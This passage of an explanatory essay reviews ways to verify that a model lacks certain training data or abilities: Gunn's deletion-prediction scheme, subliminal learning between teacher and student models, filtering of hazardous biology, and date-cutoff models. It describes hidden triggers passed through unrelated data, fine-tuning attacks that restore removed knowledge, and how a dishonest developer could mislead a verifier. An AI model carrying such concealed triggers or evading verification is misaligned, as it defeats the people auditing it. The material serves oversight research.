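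Training hundreds of models is also infeasible at the largest scales. The 2021 study used models and datasets orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3 and its training data. The score is an average over many models, so it doesn't describe the specific model a developer is selling.

### Predicting what one model would have been

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict how a particular model would have behaved without certain training data. In the precomputation stage, the developer trains the model and stores extra information about how the result depends on each training item. In the prediction stage, someone names a small set of items and a measurement, such as the probability that the model writes a certain sentence, and the scheme estimates what the measurement would have been without those items. The developer doesn't need to know during precomputation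 which items or measurement will be chosen.

Gunn gives each training item a number w. At 0 the item counts fully, and at 1 the training ignores it. The one-weight model from the forging example shows how this works. Call its weight θ, start it at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and train on the example (1, 2) and then on (1, 4). The final weight is

θ = 0.58 − 0.18w₁ − 0.38w₂ − 0.02w₁w₂

Normal training ends at a weight of 0.58. Setting w₁ to 1 gives 0.40, exactly what training on the other example alone would give. Setting both to 1 gives 0, the starting weight. The last term is needed because the two examples interact. Without it, the estimate for deleting both would be 0.02.

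For a large model, the formula has terms for single items, pairs, triples and so on. With n training items there are about n² pair terms, and n can be in the trillions, so there are too many to store. Gunn's scheme stores random mixtures of the terms instead. It repeats the training calculation k times, each time setting every w to a different random multiple of a symbol z and keeping track of the powers of z. The coefficient of z² then combines all the pair terms in known random proportions. With enough mixtures, the prediction stage can estimate the total effect of the terms that involve the deleted items.

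The number of repetitions grows as 1/ε², where ε sets the size of the error, so halving ε quadruples it. With the constants in Gunn's proof, an ε of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure require more than 80,000 repetitions of the training run. Storage grows at the same rate. Even for the small GPT-2 model, 80,000 copies of the weights would fill about 40 terabytes, and the method needs more than that because each repetition stores several coefficients per weight.

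The guarantee rests on an assumption that Gunn calls stability. In its simplest form, it is

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ 2^(−ω(r))

where T⁽ʳ⁾ collects the terms for groups of r items, the bars measure their overall size, and ω(r) grows faster than r. In other words, interactions among larger groups of items must die away very quickly. If removing one document could send the rest of the training in an unpredictable direction, the assumption would fail, and the guarantee with it. The actual error also depends on how stable the measurement is and how many items are deleted.

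Gunn tested stability on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to invent names. He made small changes to the optimiser and the network, then trained the model for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. The terms shrank fast enough to satisfy the assumption. He then used 500 repetitions to predict how well the model would handle the name "max" if the 18 names containing an "x" had been left out of its training data. Including the interactions between deleted names gave better predictions than adding up their separate effects.

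Gunn calls these experiments extremely minimal. He did not measure how stability changes as models and datasets grow, and the scheme's usefulness for a commercial model depends on that. The novel fills about 127 stretches of text in the GPT-2 run, so removing it would mean deleting about seven times as many items as he did in his test.

### What a dishonest Prover could do with the scheme

Gunn assumes that the deleted items belong to a known training set, and he does not consider a Prover that lies about that set. If the Prover trained on a novel without declaring it, there is no w for that novel to set to 1. The precomputation also produces the trained model, so if the Prover ran it without the novel, the resulting weights should differ from those of the model on sale. But to use this as a check, the Verifier would have to tell a small difference from hardware noise, a problem that already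 limits replays.

A Prover could also mislead the Verifier with a complete list. If it admits using the novel but claims that the novel made no difference, it could delete only the novel's file and leave a paraphrase and forty reviews in the data, or it could choose a measurement that hardly depends on the novel. The Verifier should therefore choose both the items to delete and the measurement. Gunn's scheme makes this practical because the Prover can commit to the precomputed information before the Verifier chooses.

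Some developers try to remove content from a finished model without referring to how they trained it. Gunn proves that no such method can guarantee success for every training procedure and still do better than retraining. For example, a training procedure could produce a blank model whenever a certain marker is in the data, and train normally otherwise. The removal method would have to reach an equivalent result from the blank model and the normally trained one, so it couldn't make real use of what the trained model contains. Developers who claim that none of the novel's influence remains after removal therefore have to support the claim with facts about the original training.

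### Paraphrase and inference

Removing a document does not remove its content from the rest of the data. Liu and colleagues' model still learned many of the removed passages from near-copies, and a model could learn the novel's whole plot from a paraphrase.

A model might also work out something that no document states. Suppose the suspects in the novel are a doctor, a niece and a gardener. One review complains that the doctor dies too early to be the killer, and another praises the twist that clears the niece. A model trained on both reviews could infer that the gardener is the killer, even though neither review mentions the gardener. An inspector who checked every document for the killer's name would find nothing to remove. The same applies to a hazardous procedure whose steps appear separately in ordinary textbooks.

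### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Synthetic data can also bring in excluded content if a developer trains a "student" model on text generated by a "teacher" model that was trained on that content. An inspector could search the text for passages about the content, but the student can also pick up some of the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

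Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design:

1. They tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student, which starts as an ordinary copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
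4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In one of their tests, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. The share of the model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning to 50.4 per cent afterwards. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained on a million number sequences named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings.

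Abilities can pass to the student in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 general requests. They removed everything that mentioned counting or spelling and trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, and to 59.8 per cent when they trained only certain layers in both models. A control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers scored 26.6 per cent.

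They also tested whether the student could learn something it could not have known before, how to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. The student learned part of it from unrelated text. Its predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When trained on the text alone, the student learned to answer in the right format but explained none of the variation. A Verifier should therefore count a teacher's probabilities as training data and ask the Prover to declare them.

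Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't say how often it happens in commercial training. None of the experiments showed the transfer of a novel's plot or the skill of writing exploits. But the results undermine the common argument that synthetic data must be safe if nobody can find the forbidden subject in them.

### Must the teacher and student be the same model?

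Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their mathematical explanation is that if both start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this transfer requires shared starting weights.

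Several later experiments had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen and OLMo models, in both directions, and concluded that none did. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on their letter counter's answers, and it scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control. The same model could learn to count letters when they trained it directly, reaching 80.9 per cent.

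However, other researchers have found weak transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student never answered "cat" in 1,000 answers before training, but did so in a few per cent of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that shared some parts of their history but not others in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far that probability exceeded the matched control's.

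| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| the same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude every student that failed to beat all the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. But Tang and colleagues found more successes in every row than chance would explain. Using a different base model greatly weakens transfer through numbers but doesn't reliably prevent it.

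The difference between models matters less when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method, partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name. In a related test, they removed animal names from the calculation, and almost nothing transferred from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

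Nief and colleagues also report that the effect disappears when the developer trains all the student's weights instead of a small set of extra ones. This condition does not hold for every model either, since Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

Filtering documents one at a time is unlikely to help. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model survived. The surviving signal was in the frequencies across the whole dataset, so no single sequence contained anything to remove. The Verifier is safer treating the teacher's training data as part of the student's and requiring evidence for both.

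### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether excluding a subject from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter kept any document containing fewer than two terms from a technical list, about 91 per cent of the data, and flagged the rest. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

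O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions test harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so a model can score above chance without knowing the biology. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

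On the version with separate answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models with the best safeguards added after training. The unfiltered model had scored above 50 per cent on the original public test.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this better than any model whose safeguards had been added after training. Earlier researchers had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not very much. But they think good data would be harder for an attacker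 to obtain than compute, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web can find such passages itself, so a person may still get an answer from it even if its weights don't contain the knowledge.

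Circuit breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, did prevent the models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the models were fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

The filter works on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it would not work on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it than unfiltered ones. Filtering would probably work only partly on software exploits, because a model that can write and debug ordinary programs already has much of the skill.

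### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers exclude everything written after a certain date from a model's training data. Economists want such models so they can test forecasts without the model having read about the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish texts from before 1918 and lists several others. One is TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Another is TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

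A cutoff date makes leakage easy to look for, because the Verifier can ask the model about thousands of later events and does not need a list of forbidden documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two leaks in earlier models. One model, supposedly trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another, with 13 billion weights and a cutoff of 1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

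The Google phrase can only have come from modern text. The president's name is weaker evidence, because Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930 and a model could have guessed that he would become president. An evaluator could distinguish leakage from inference with a long series of correct answers about unpredictable events, but not with just one correct answer.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reviews a more systematic test, in which Gao and colleagues gave a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and measured the probability of any answer other than "unknown". The probability fell sharply for dates after the training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that a model told to ignore what happened after an earlier date still recalls economic figures from later years.

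Leaks can also enter during fine-tuning. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a modern model to screen each fine-tuning example and kept only those the model classed as timeless. But the paper's screening instructions counted a fact as time-sensitive only if it could go out of date. One of their examples of a timeless statement describes a feature of React 18, the 2022 version of a web-programming library. A model with a 2015 cutoff could learn from that sentence that React 18 exists.

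### What a failed test of ability can certify

If a model passes a test of the excluded skill, the claim that it lacks the skill is false. If it fails, the Verifier can certify only that it failed under the conditions of the test. For example, if a model can't answer any of 300 randomly chosen questions about events after its cutoff, the Verifier can be 95 per cent confident that it would answer no more than about 1 per cent of questions from the same source asked in the same way.

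A test can miss a trait that different wording would reveal. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 per cent when the prompt had no opening instructions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on its number sequences. The students replied in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with the names used to train the teacher, and to none of the prompts without a female name. A Verifier whose prompts contained no female names would have missed this. A dishonest Prover could choose a trigger that is much harder to find by accident.

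A certificate of missing ability should therefore state which questions the Verifier asked, whether the model had documents or search tools, and how much fine-tuning it received and on what data. O'Brien and colleagues' result could support a statement that the score stayed low after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether the score would stay low after 3 billion tokens or under a better attack, because testers can show only that their own methods failed.

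The score can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting them to know less. The training often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A Verifier who relied on the score would have concluded that the models had learned facts missing from their training data.

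Further training can help the Verifier work out why a model scored low. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models that had been trained on the hazardous biology and protected only by circuit breaking quickly regained that knowledge, while the filtered models did not. A score that stays low after such fine-tuning is therefore some evidence that the developer left the material out of training rather than suppressing it afterwards. However, the comparison involved only honest developers and one subject, and a Prover that knew about the test could look for longer-lasting suppression. The test is also of little use to the novelist, because a model trained on her book only once may have nothing detectable to regain.
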